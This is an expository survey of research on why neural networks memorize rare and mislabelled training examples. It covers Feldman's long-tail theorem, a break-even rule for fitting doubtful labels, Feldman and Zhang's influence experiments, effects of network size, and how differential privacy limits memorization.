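Suppose a ten-class problem has 100 singletons, 10 of them with wrong labels, and the rest of the data does not help to predict any of them. An algorithm that fits all 100 labels gets 90 subpopulations right, while one that ignores the labels and guesses gets about 10 right. The theorem gives the same difference of 80, because a guess contradicts the recorded label 90 times in 100 and each contradiction adds the margin, 0.89, to the expected number of errors.

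All the benefit comes from the 90 correct labels. Fitting the 10 wrong ones never helps, because it makes the classifier wrong on those 10 subpopulations, and any other prediction for them would be at least as good. An algorithm that could identify the wrong labels would fit the other 90, guess among the remaining nine classes for these 10, and get about 91 right. When an algorithm can't identify the wrong labels, fitting all the singletons helps overall.

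Feldman's wording varies. The abstract says that "even labels of outliers and noisy labels need to be memorized", without qualification. The body says that near-optimal accuracy requires fitting "(some) mislabeled examples", and the introduction adds that memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary, and can be harmful, when the dataset has many other examples of the same subpopulation. The theorem supports the version in the body. The confusion arises partly because "noisy label" can mean either a label that is wrong or a label from a process that sometimes errs. The theorem concerns labels from such a process. Feldman and Zhang distinguish the two ideas, writing that fitting mislabelled examples does not improve accuracy on new data, but that memorizing them is necessary when nothing separates them from useful examples.

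Fitting labels that may be wrong can also be justified without assuming a long tail. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, studied two-class problems in which the chance of a wrong label may vary from example to example. They showed that choosing the classifier in a given family with the fewest training errors, as if every label were correct, adds an error at most proportional to the noise level, compared with the best classifier in that family on clean data. They also proved that in the worst case no method that sees only noisy examples can avoid an added error proportional to the average noise rate. Without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data, treating every label as correct is therefore as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case result, however, and is of little use for a dataset where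 wrong labels are easy to spot.

A model can also fit noise as a side effect of fitting the signal. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, analysed linear regression with more input variables than examples, where each training target is a true value plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When the noise is small, an estimator can reach the lowest prediction error only if its training error is on the order of $\sigma^4$. With twice as many variables as examples and $\sigma^2=0.01$, their formula puts the limit at about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. The best estimator therefore reproduces nearly all the noise in its training targets, though a small amount of regularization still beats an exact fit. Fitting the noise has no value in itself, just as fitting a false label has none in Feldman's model, but an estimator that fits the targets more loosely also loses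 some of the signal. This mechanism doesn't depend on rare subpopulations, so evidence that accurate models fit noise is not by itself evidence for the long-tail explanation.

### A break-even rule

The 100 singletons suggest a simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as one of Feldman's theorems. Let $q$ be the probability that a singleton's label is wrong, and let $g$ be the probability that the rest of the data predicts its true label. Fitting the recorded label gives the right answer with probability $1-q$. Discarding it and relying on the rest of the data gives the right answer with probability $g$. Discarding pays only when

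$$g>1-q.$$

In the example, $g$ is 10% and $1-q$ is 90%, so discarding the label is much worse than fitting it. For the clear photograph of a tabby labelled "dog", thousands of correctly labelled tabbies raise $g$ to about 99%, so discarding the label is better.

The rule also applies to part of a dataset. Suppose a filter flags 20 of the 100 singletons, including 8 of the 10 wrong labels. Discarding the flagged labels reduces the number of right answers from 90 to about 80, because the 80 unflagged labels give 78 and guessing on the other 20 gives about 2. If $g$ is 10%, discarding the flagged labels helps only when more than 90% of them are wrong. If the rest of the data could predict the flagged examples' true labels 70% of the time, the same filter would give 78 + 14 = 92 right answers, two more than with no filter. A filter's value therefore depends as much on how accurately the discarded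 labels can be replaced as on how many errors it finds.

So far the rule compares two policies on average. Under one common noise model it also decides individual cases. Suppose annotators err with probability $q$ and their errors fall evenly on the $m-1$ wrong classes. The rest of the data gives probability $g$ to its favourite label $z$ and divides the remainder evenly among the others. The recorded label is some other label $y$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $y$ against $z$ are

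$$\frac{\Pr[y\text{ is true}]}{\Pr[z\text{ is true}]}=\frac{\frac{1-g}{m-1}\,(1-q)}{g\,\frac{q}{m-1}}=\frac{(1-g)(1-q)}{g\,q}.$$

This exceeds 1 exactly when $g<1-q$, so the threshold is the same, as long as the recorded label is a better guess than one of the remaining classes.

The threshold can be surprisingly high. Suppose the animal collection has ten classes, one of them "other mammal", and a 10% error rate. Its only colugo is labeled "bird". The colugo has fur and a mammal's face, so judging from the other photographs alone, "other mammal" has a probability of 80%. Once the recorded label is taken into account, "bird" is still more probable, at 65% against 29%. This is because an annotator who slips could choose any of nine wrong classes, and would choose "bird" by mistake for only about one in 90 photographs.

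That calculation fails if annotators have a reason to confuse the two. If everyone who mislabels an "other mammal" writes "bird", that mistake becomes nine times as likely, and the threshold for $g$ drops from 90% to 50%. The algorithm should then reject the label. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on which mistakes annotators make as well as how often they make them.

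### Where the argument stops

The case for fitting a wrong label weakens very quickly when there are similar examples. Suppose one kind of example appears three times, twice labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog". If the two labels were equally probable at the start, and errors are independent, occur 10% of the time and fall evenly on nine wrong classes, the odds are 81 to 1 that "cat" is correct. An algorithm that fits the lone "dog" label then loses accuracy.

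Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, calculated how much error a model adds by fitting wrong labels. Liu kept Feldman's frequencies but drew a label independently for each copy of a point, whereas Feldman's noisy labelling gives all copies the same label. Liu assumed that a model that memorizes a repeated point's labels predicts each one in proportion to how often it occurs. If 5 of a kind's 25 labels are wrong, the model is wrong on a fifth of new examples of that kind. The expected frequency of a kind seen 25 times in $n$ draws is roughly $25/n$, so the added error is about $5/n$, compared with $0.47/n$ for one wrong singleton in the Zipf example. Memorized noise therefore adds more error on common kinds, though much of the difference arises because they contain more wrong labels.

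Wrong labels are much easier to repair on frequent examples than on rare ones. With two classes and a 20% error rate, the majority of 25 independent labels is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. An example that appears only once has no other labels to outvote a wrong one, so its error rate stays at 20%. The correction methods that Liu analysed in effect rely on this majority, so they help with high probability on frequent examples and often fail on rare ones.

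Networks can fit wrong labels even when the rest of the data contradicts them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on additions, some with false answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By training step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum, 5485, on nearly all the corrupted examples, although they had never seen those correct answers. They learned the false answers only afterwards, and by the end they reproduced nearly all of them. Here $g$ was close to 1, so the confidence margin was zero and Feldman's theorem gave no reason to fit the false answers, but training still rewarded the models for matching them. So we can't conclude that fitting a wrong label was worthwhile just because a network did it.

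The decision also depends on the noise rate among singletons. Feldman notes that most benchmark datasets have few wrong labels and that these fall mainly on atypical examples. The low overall error rate favours fitting singletons, but the concentration of errors on atypical examples counts against it. In the Zipf example, singletons make up 17% of the training set. If 5% of all labels are wrong and every error falls on a singleton, 29% of the singletons have wrong labels. Fitting them still gives the right answer 71% of the time, which is better than guessing with either two classes or ten. If 10% of all labels are wrong, the share of wrong singleton labels rises to 59%. Fitting is then right 41% of the time, which is better than guessing with ten classes (10%) but worse than guessing with two (50%). In the two-class case, the algorithm would do best to predict the opposite of each singleton's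 recorded label.

Liu suggests that error rates may well be higher on rare examples, since people find them harder to recognise. Benchmarks may understate this problem. Cheng and colleagues point out that the makers of datasets such as ImageNet often left out images on which annotators disagreed, which removed some of the most doubtful labels. A less carefully assembled dataset could have a similar long tail and far more errors in it.

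A step in the proof also fails when label errors depend on frequency. Feldman's Theorem 2.4 assumes that noise is unrelated to how common a point is, so every singleton has the same expected frequency whether or not its label is right. False labels do little damage if they fall mostly on outliers, which seldom recur, but each one adds more error than the estimate based on $\tau_1$ if they fall mostly on atypical kinds.

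Systematic errors cause a different failure, because similar examples then support the mistake. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 wild-animal images in ImageNet's validation set, chosen as a representative sample of the dataset. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The rate was 7% for birds, 27% for reptiles, and over 90% in five classes. The black-footed ferret is endangered and nocturnal, and nearly all of the 50 images in its class were mislabeled, most of them showing domestic ferrets inside houses. The original annotators were members of the public without special training, who worked from images that a web search had returned for the animal's name.

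If the training images have the same fault, the rest of the data almost never gives the true answer for a domestic ferret, so $g$ is near zero, and neither fitting the label nor discarding it produces a correct prediction. A genuine black-footed ferret would then look unlike most of its supposed class, and a rule that discards unusual examples could remove the one correct label. Test accuracy may not reveal any of this, because a classifier that repeats the error matches test labels that contain it.

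The theorem also treats all mistakes as equal, but in many uses some do more harm than others. For example, a collection of mushroom photographs might contain a singleton labelled "edible", with a 90% probability that the label is correct. Fitting it minimises the expected number of mistakes. But if calling a poisonous mushroom edible does 50 times as much harm as calling an edible one poisonous, fitting the label has an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5, while treating the mushroom as poisonous has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it is better not to fit the label even though it is very probably correct.

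### Which assumptions make wrong labels indistinguishable

Li and colleagues list two assumptions behind the theory's treatment of noise: that an algorithm cannot reliably distinguish atypical examples from noise or outliers, and that the noise rate is low. The theorem needs neither assumption in quite this form. As the table above shows, the noise rate can be high as long as the recorded label remains the most probable one. The theorem also does not assume that wrong labels are indistinguishable from rare correct ones. The margin measures how indistinguishable they are, and it falls to zero when the rest of the data shows that a label is wrong. Indistinguishability comes from more specific assumptions about what the algorithm can learn from other examples.

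The most important of these conditions is that labels in one subpopulation reveal little about labels in another. This keeps $g$ low, and Cheng and colleagues identify it as the condition under which Feldman proved that memorization is necessary. The general theorem allows related subpopulations to share information, but the case for memorizing weakens as their labels become easier to predict. Subpopulations of real photographs do share some information. For example, a network trained on other nocturnal birds has a better than even chance of correctly labeling some owls that were not in its training data, but a lower chance with a nightjar that looks like bark.

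A singleton must also have no close neighbours that would reveal its label. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that if each example and its two nearest neighbours share a true label, the pattern of agreement among their three recorded labels is enough to estimate the noise without knowing which labels are correct. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) considers several independent labels for the same example instead of neighbours, and cites an earlier finding that at least three informative labels are necessary. A singleton in Feldman's sense has one label and no near neighbour of its own kind, so it meets neither condition. Adding two more annotators would resolve the uncertainty over many random errors, but not over errors that all three annotators share, such as believing that bats are birds.

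More data of the same kind will not always show whether a label is wrong either. Suppose that among thousands of similar photographs, 90% are labelled "wolf" and 10% "dog". Annotators may have mislabelled a tenth of the wolves, or a tenth of the animals may really be dogs. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows more generally that, without further structural assumptions, different combinations of true classes and error rates can produce exactly the same observed data, even if the errors depend only on the true class. Feldman's model excludes the second explanation by giving each subpopulation a single true label. That assumption makes it possible to identify errors among common examples from the majority label, but it is least plausible for animals that people find hard to tell apart.

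Finally, the algorithm must have no other information about how reliable a particular label is. Annotators often know when they are unsure. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses a confidence score for each label to make learning from noisy labels tractable when error rates vary between examples. Such scores would let an algorithm replace the average $q$ in the break-even rule with a separate value for each singleton. A score would have to be very low to justify discarding a singleton. With ten classes and no help from the rest of the data, a label that an annotator is only 30% sure of is still three times as likely to be correct as a random guess.

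## What do trained networks memorize, and does it help them?

Feldman's theorem concerns an average over assumed frequencies. Nobody knows the true frequencies of the subpopulations in ImageNet, so the theorem can't be checked against it directly. But the theory predicts that in trained networks, many memorized training images should each raise accuracy on a few similar test images. It also predicts that most of those test images should depend on only one training image, because the argument is about singletons. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang ran the first direct test of these predictions, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training images in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

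### Estimating the scores

The test requires memorization scores and also influence, which is the change in accuracy on one test example caused by including one training example:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

Here $(x'_j,y'_j)$ is the $j$-th test example. An example's memorization score is its influence on itself.

Instead of leaving out one image at a time, Feldman and Zhang left out 30% of them:

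1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat with a fresh random 70% each time, for 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100.
3. For each training image, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not. The estimated memorization score is the share of the first group that predicts the recorded label, minus the share of the second group that does.
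4. To estimate the image's influence on a test image, compare the same two groups on the test image.

The method takes less compute because it uses every network to estimate memorization for every image. On ImageNet, about 1,400 networks train on any given image and 600 do not, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is at most 0.024.

These estimates are not quite leave-one-out scores. Suppose a collection contains exactly two nightjars, and training on either one is enough to label both correctly. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. But when a random 70% subset omits the first nightjar, it also omits the second about 30% of the time, so the estimated score of each is about 0.3. With three, the estimate falls to about 0.09. A moderate score can therefore belong to an example that is one of a pair, or to the only example of its kind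 if the network sometimes labels it correctly without training on it.

### Removing the memorized images

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 410,000, had estimated memorization scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images (36%) scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

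To find out whether the memorized images were useful, Feldman and Zhang deleted them and retrained. On ImageNet, deleting the 32% of images with the highest memorization scores reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting a random 32% reduced it by about 2.6. If the memorized labels had been mostly wrong, deleting them should have done less harm than deleting images at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random deletion does less harm because most of the images it removes are easy ones the network doesn't need. The difference is only 0.8 points, though, and a random 32% of the dataset also includes about 32% of the memorized images.

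Deleting $0.32n$ images lost 3.4 points, or about $0.11/n$ per image. This can be roughly compared with the theory's ten-class Zipf example, where guessing on a singleton instead of fitting it raises error by about $0.42/n$. The lower figure for ImageNet could reflect wrong labels, memorized images that don't help with similar ones, or subpopulation frequencies that differ from Zipf's. We can't tell which from the deletion experiment.

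It also can't show that each deleted image was useful, because the benefit of the correct labels in the group could outweigh the harm of the wrong ones. Only the influence estimates can provide evidence about particular labels.

### Test images that depend on one training image

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. They kept a pair if the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

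| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Distinct test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with exactly one influential training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On each dataset, at least 87% of the influenced test images had only one influential training image. Few of these pairs of training and test images are likely to be due to chance, since the influence threshold on ImageNet is about six standard errors above zero. It is less certain which pairs close to the threshold belong on the list. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

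The nightjar example helps interpret the last row of the table. A test image with two equally helpful training images would show an influence of about 0.3 from each, so it would appear in two pairs. With three, each influence would be only about 0.09, and the test image would not appear at all. The results therefore show that test images depend on one training image much more often than on two, but they can't show how many depend on small groups of three or more.

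Feldman and Zhang then removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 images, or about 2% of the training set. Test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the high-influence pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed, as Feldman's model predicts.

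The 2.54-point loss would probably be smaller on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose these training images for their influence on the 888 test images and then measured accuracy on those same test images. A new test set would contain fewer matches for the chosen images and more for other memorized images.

### Near-duplicates and missing matches

Some of the pairs are artifacts of how people collected the images. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. CIFAR-100 is known for such duplicates. A network that memorizes one copy classifies the other correctly, but people seldom use a classifier on near-copies of its training photographs, so memorizing them helps less in practice than on the benchmark.

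More than 80% of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and most of these showed visually similar subjects in photographs from different sets. Near-duplicates are therefore a minority of the pairs, but they account for more of the lost accuracy than their number suggests because their influences are the largest. Becker and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiments on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicated test images with new ones. Suppressing memorization did less harm there, and they concluded that duplicates explain part of the harm on the original dataset.

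Influenced test images also make up only 2.92% of ImageNet's test set. The share for CIFAR-100 is 8.88%, close to the Zipf example, where about 8% of new examples belong to a subpopulation seen exactly once in training. However, duplicates raise the CIFAR-100 figure and the influence threshold lowers it. For the other 97% of ImageNet's test images, the experiment found no strong dependence on a single memorized image, though weaker influences from many images could still add up. On a test set of 50,000, 3.4 points of accuracy is about 1,700 images.

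Most memorized images did not have a high influence on any test image. The 1,641 ImageNet pairs contain at most 0.4% of the 410,000 memorized training images. But ImageNet's training set is about 26 times the size of its test set, so a subpopulation with a frequency of one in $n$ has only about a 4% chance of appearing in the test set. We would therefore expect most useful singletons to have no match. The observed share is only a tenth of that 4%, which might be because many of the memorized images were outliers, wrongly labeled or weakly coupled to their subpopulations. For any particular image without a match, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations and the chance absence of its subpopulation from the test set.

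### Where the information is stored

Training thousands of full networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet-50 on the full dataset, kept the features from its second-to-last layer, and trained only a new final layer on each random 70% subset. This was 720 times faster, but just 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

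The shortcut failed because the features already contained information about the labels. The network had learned its features from all 50,000 labelled images, including those the new final layer was not trained on. It had placed a memorized image's features close to those of other images in its class, so the new layer could label the image correctly without training on it. The new layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, compared with 72.3% for whole networks trained on 70% of the data. The shortcut found 457 pairs with influences above 0.15, but in most pairs the two images had no visible similarity.

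Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorization happens in the features. Becker and colleagues later found supporting evidence by repeating their random-label test at each depth of a vision transformer. Accuracy was almost zero after the first layer but high at later ones, so information that identifies individual images was easier to read from the more abstract features.

This ability to identify images is different from label memorization. Becker and colleagues compared random-label accuracy with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out scores, image by image, on CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of only 0.08. Repeated estimates of an image's random-label accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. They argue that the leave-one-out score measures generalization, because it depends on whether the network can label an image without having seen it.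 They add that two similar images that differ from everything else would not score highly even if the network had memorized both. Both points are right, but they are objections only if the score is supposed to measure everything that a network stores about an image. The score measures whether a network can infer an image's label from the rest of the data, which is what the long-tail argument is about.

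Memorizing a label also does not guarantee that it will affect predictions on similar images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became increasingly confident while disagreeing more with each other. They would have agreed if each had given a test image the label of its nearest training image, using the same measure of similarity. The result does not rule out strong coupling between real rare examples and similar test images, because random labels also give most test images neighbours with conflicting labels. Feldman and Zhang's pairs are better evidence about real rare examples, because the memorized labels in those pairs did change predictions on similar images.

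### Text classifiers

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) tested the theory on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and assigning questions and answers to topics (Yahoo! Answers). They fine-tuned the output layer and the last two of the six transformer layers in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

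Instead of training thousands of models, they estimated memorization from a single trained model with an influence function:

$$\mathcal{M}(z)=-\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x;\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $z=(x,y)$ is a training example, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters, $L$ the loss on the example, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The formula approximates how quickly the model's probability for the example's recorded label would rise if the example had slightly more weight in training. The result is a rate rather than a difference between two probabilities, so it can exceed 1, and some of the highest values were above 20.

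The most memorized examples were less typical of their class. SST-2 labels the sentiment of each phrase, so Zheng and Jiang could count the positive phrases in each sentence. Positive phrases made up 35.8% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative sentences, 23.2% in negative sentences overall and 14.9% in the least memorized tenth. Positive sentences showed the reverse pattern. In SNLI, one of the most memorized examples required the model to treat "keyboard" and "piano" as synonyms, a pairing that appeared only twice in the training data.

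Removing the most memorized 30% of SST-2 reduced test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The direction matches the ImageNet result, but the difference on SST-2 amounts to only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. The measure is also less direct, and Li and colleagues note that influence functions become less accurate in deep networks, although Zheng and Jiang found that theirs gave the expected result when they removed images from CIFAR-10. Zheng and Jiang confirmed that highly ranked examples are atypical and useful as a group, but they did not test the theory's more specific prediction for text, that some test sentences depend on a single training sentence.

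A similar pattern appears when networks learn image features without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorized images from this unlabeled training reduced accuracy on later classification tasks more than removing random images did, even when the later task used a different dataset. Because the initial training uses no labels, this result supports only the broader claim that unusual examples are valuable for learning.

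### What happens in larger networks

Feldman and Zhang also compared ResNet-50 with three other architectures on CIFAR-100. The networks memorized largely the same images, and differences in their memorization scores corresponded to differences in their accuracy. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) studied network size more systematically. They estimated memorization scores for networks of different sizes using 400 random subsets, each containing 70% of the training data.

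On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose as depth increased from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. This follows from the score's link to the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out images. If a deeper network raises training accuracy from 80% to 100% and accuracy on left-out images from 55% to 65%, the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, any further improvement on left-out images lowers the average. On ImageNet, the networks never reached 100% training accuracy, and the average score kept rising with size.

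Individual scores changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. As the networks grew, more images had scores close to zero and more had scores close to one. Lukasik and colleagues followed each CIFAR-100 image across network sizes, counting changes below 0.05 as no change. Scores stayed constant for 24% of images, rose for 18%, fell for 15%, and rose and then fell for 32%, while the rest followed no clear pattern. These counts don't support the abstract's claim that larger models memorize most examples less, because even the falling and rise-then-fall groups together make up less than half of the images.

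When Lukasik and colleagues inspected the images, those with rising scores were often mislabelled or showed more than one object, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. Those with falling scores were usually difficult but correctly labelled. One explanation is that larger networks can predict more of the difficult correct labels from the rest of the data, so they memorize them less. Wrong labels don't become easier to predict this way, but larger networks are better able to fit them. If this holds generally, wrong and ambiguous labels make up a growing share of what networks memorize as they get larger. However, the evidence comes from inspecting selected images, not from independently checking the labels.

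Lukasik and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small network to match a larger network's predictions instead of the recorded labels. The distilled networks memorized less but were more accurate on new images. Doubtful labels may explain this apparent conflict with the theory. In one comparison, 97% of the images whose memorization scores fell under distillation belonged to the group whose scores rise with network size, so distillation mostly reduced memorization of images whose labels were often doubtful.

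Network size is only one influence on the scores. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) trained 250 networks per setting on random halves of the data, which gives noisier estimates than Feldman and Zhang's. They scored images from the same ten CIFAR-100 classes while varying the total number of classes from 10 to 100, and the scores rose as they added classes. They suggest that a network with limited capacity has to learn more general features when there are more classes, and that these features cover fewer of the unusual images. The extra classes also give the network more ways to mislabel an image it hasn't seen, which would raise the image's score even if capacity were unlimited.

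Kozal and colleagues found that as a network was widened, the average score soon stopped rising, but the number of images with very high scores kept growing. Deeper networks had lower scores, though the two deepest also overfitted, so depth may not be the cause. In Attri and Guth's random-label experiments, the width needed to fit the training set grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so 16 times as many images required about three times the width. These experiments measure how many arbitrary labels a network can fit, but the network may not need to memorize real ones.

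Two other recent studies link high scores to rarity. Zhou and colleagues adapted the estimator to their digit-adding task, using changes in loss instead of accuracy, and trained 100 models on random 80% subsets. Examples containing a digit they had made rare averaged 2.41, far above the usual training loss. The scores ranged up to 80, however, so rarity alone doesn't determine how much a model memorizes. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares Feldman and Zhang's published CIFAR-100 scores with a geometric measure of how well the training set covers the area around each image. Images with poorer coverage tended to have higher scores. We would expect this of singletons, but isolated outliers also have poor coverage.

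*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that larger language models reproduce more of their training text, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in it. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) reports the same effect of size within the GPT-2 family. Neither result conflicts with the decline in average scores on CIFAR-100, because reproducing a text is different from memorizing a label.

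## What is lost when memorization is suppressed?

Feldman and Zhang measured the value of memorized images by deleting them from the training set. Privacy protection, compression and regularization leave the training set unchanged but limit, to some extent, how much a network can memorize. They do this without any information about which labels are wrong, so if the long-tail theory is right, they should remove some of the network's rare knowledge as well as its memorized errors.

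### How differential privacy caps the memorization score

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example can change the result of training very much. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the probability of any outcome after training on one set is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability after training on the other, plus $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in a million.

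The outcome that matters here is that the model predicts an example's recorded label. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the probability of this when the example is in the training set, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the probability without it. The guarantee says that $p_{\text{in}}\le e^{\varepsilon}p_{\text{out}}+\delta$. Subtracting $p_{\text{out}}$ from both sides gives

$$\mathrm{mem}=p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}\;\le\;(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p_{\text{out}}+\delta.$$

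Because $p_{\text{out}}$ is at most 1, the score cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$, the limit Feldman gives. The cap is much lower for labels that a model cannot predict from the rest of the data.

Suppose an algorithm with $\varepsilon=1$ would call the camouflaged nightjar a bird in 6% of runs when trained without its photograph. Adding the photograph can raise this to at most 16%. If the algorithm would call the mislabelled tabby a dog in 3% of runs without its photograph, adding it can raise this to at most 8%. The guarantee stops the algorithm from learning the nightjar as well as from fitting the false label.

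Feldman combined this limit with the theorem on wrong labels. When ten classes are equally likely for a singleton, a private algorithm fits its label with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/10$, ignoring $\delta$, which is 27% at $\varepsilon=1$. In the ten-class Zipf example with clean labels, the algorithm then loses at least 5.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7 for one that guesses on every singleton. The limit loosens quickly for kinds with more examples, because changing $\ell$ labels together can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\ell\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is 74% for a kind seen twice, and for a kind seen three times it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the algorithm.

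With ten classes, the formal guarantee also stops limiting accuracy on singletons once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2.3. Most of the experiments described below use values between about 4 and 9, so the accuracy lost in them must be caused by the way private training works, not by the guarantee.

Early private training reduced accuracy substantially. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Feldman also cites a 2019 comparison in which the images that ordinary networks classified correctly but private ones misclassified were either outliers or atypical examples.

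### Unequal losses across groups

In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. An example's gradient describes how changing the weights would change the error on that example. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), clips (shortens) any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and then adds random noise to the sum. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect.

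In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that differentially private training can reduce accuracy far more for small groups than for large ones. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A network trained without differential privacy still reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while a private network with $\varepsilon=6.23$ reached only 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

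To find out why, they measured the gradients. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12 early in training, compared with less than 3 for well-represented digits, but all these averages fell below 1 within ten passes through the data. Clipping shortened the longest gradients most, so the network learned 8s more slowly. With clipping alone, the average gradient for 8s started at 116 and took 50 passes to fall below 20, but accuracy on 8s still reached 93% by the end. Most of the damage therefore came from combining clipping with noise, because the noise can easily swamp two or three shortened gradients.

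Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar differences in classifiers trained on faces, where 500 of 30,000 images showed people with darker skin, and on tweets, where 1,000 of 61,000 were in African-American English. But these groups are much larger than a singleton. The experiments show that limiting the influence of individual examples can harm small groups, which is a broader effect than the loss of memorized labels.

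Feldman calculated how unmemorized singletons could produce the same inequality. In the calculation, two groups each have ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations in a Zipf distribution, but one group contributes 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. If no memorization score can exceed 0.5, the larger group loses about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and the smaller group about 3.5, because singletons make up more of its data. Greater variety also increases the loss, to about 3.1 points for a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations.

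How much accuracy a group loses under private training depends on more than the group's size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that their private network did well on photographs of reptiles, even though its training set of plant and animal photographs contained relatively few of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an image test in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an under-represented class. But on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the complexity of each group's data may matter as well as its size. This fits the long-tail account, because a group that follows a simple rule has little rare knowledge to lose.

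### Private training and unusual examples

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed DP-SGD in a small two-layer network. In their model, each example combines a feature shared by its whole class with a part that varies between examples but follows a statistical pattern that differs from class to class. They call the varying part "noise", although all the labels are correct. A network can classify an example from the shared feature or, when that feature is weak, from patterns it has memorized in the varying part.

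They derived one upper limit on test error for all examples and another for unusual ones, whose varying parts align strongly with the weights of a network trained without privacy. The noise added for privacy raises both limits. For unusual examples, its contribution also grows with roughly the square root of the number of input dimensions, so if the two limits are equal without privacy, the one for unusual examples tends to rise faster. A higher limit does not prove higher error, so the claim that unusual examples suffer more depends on the experiments.

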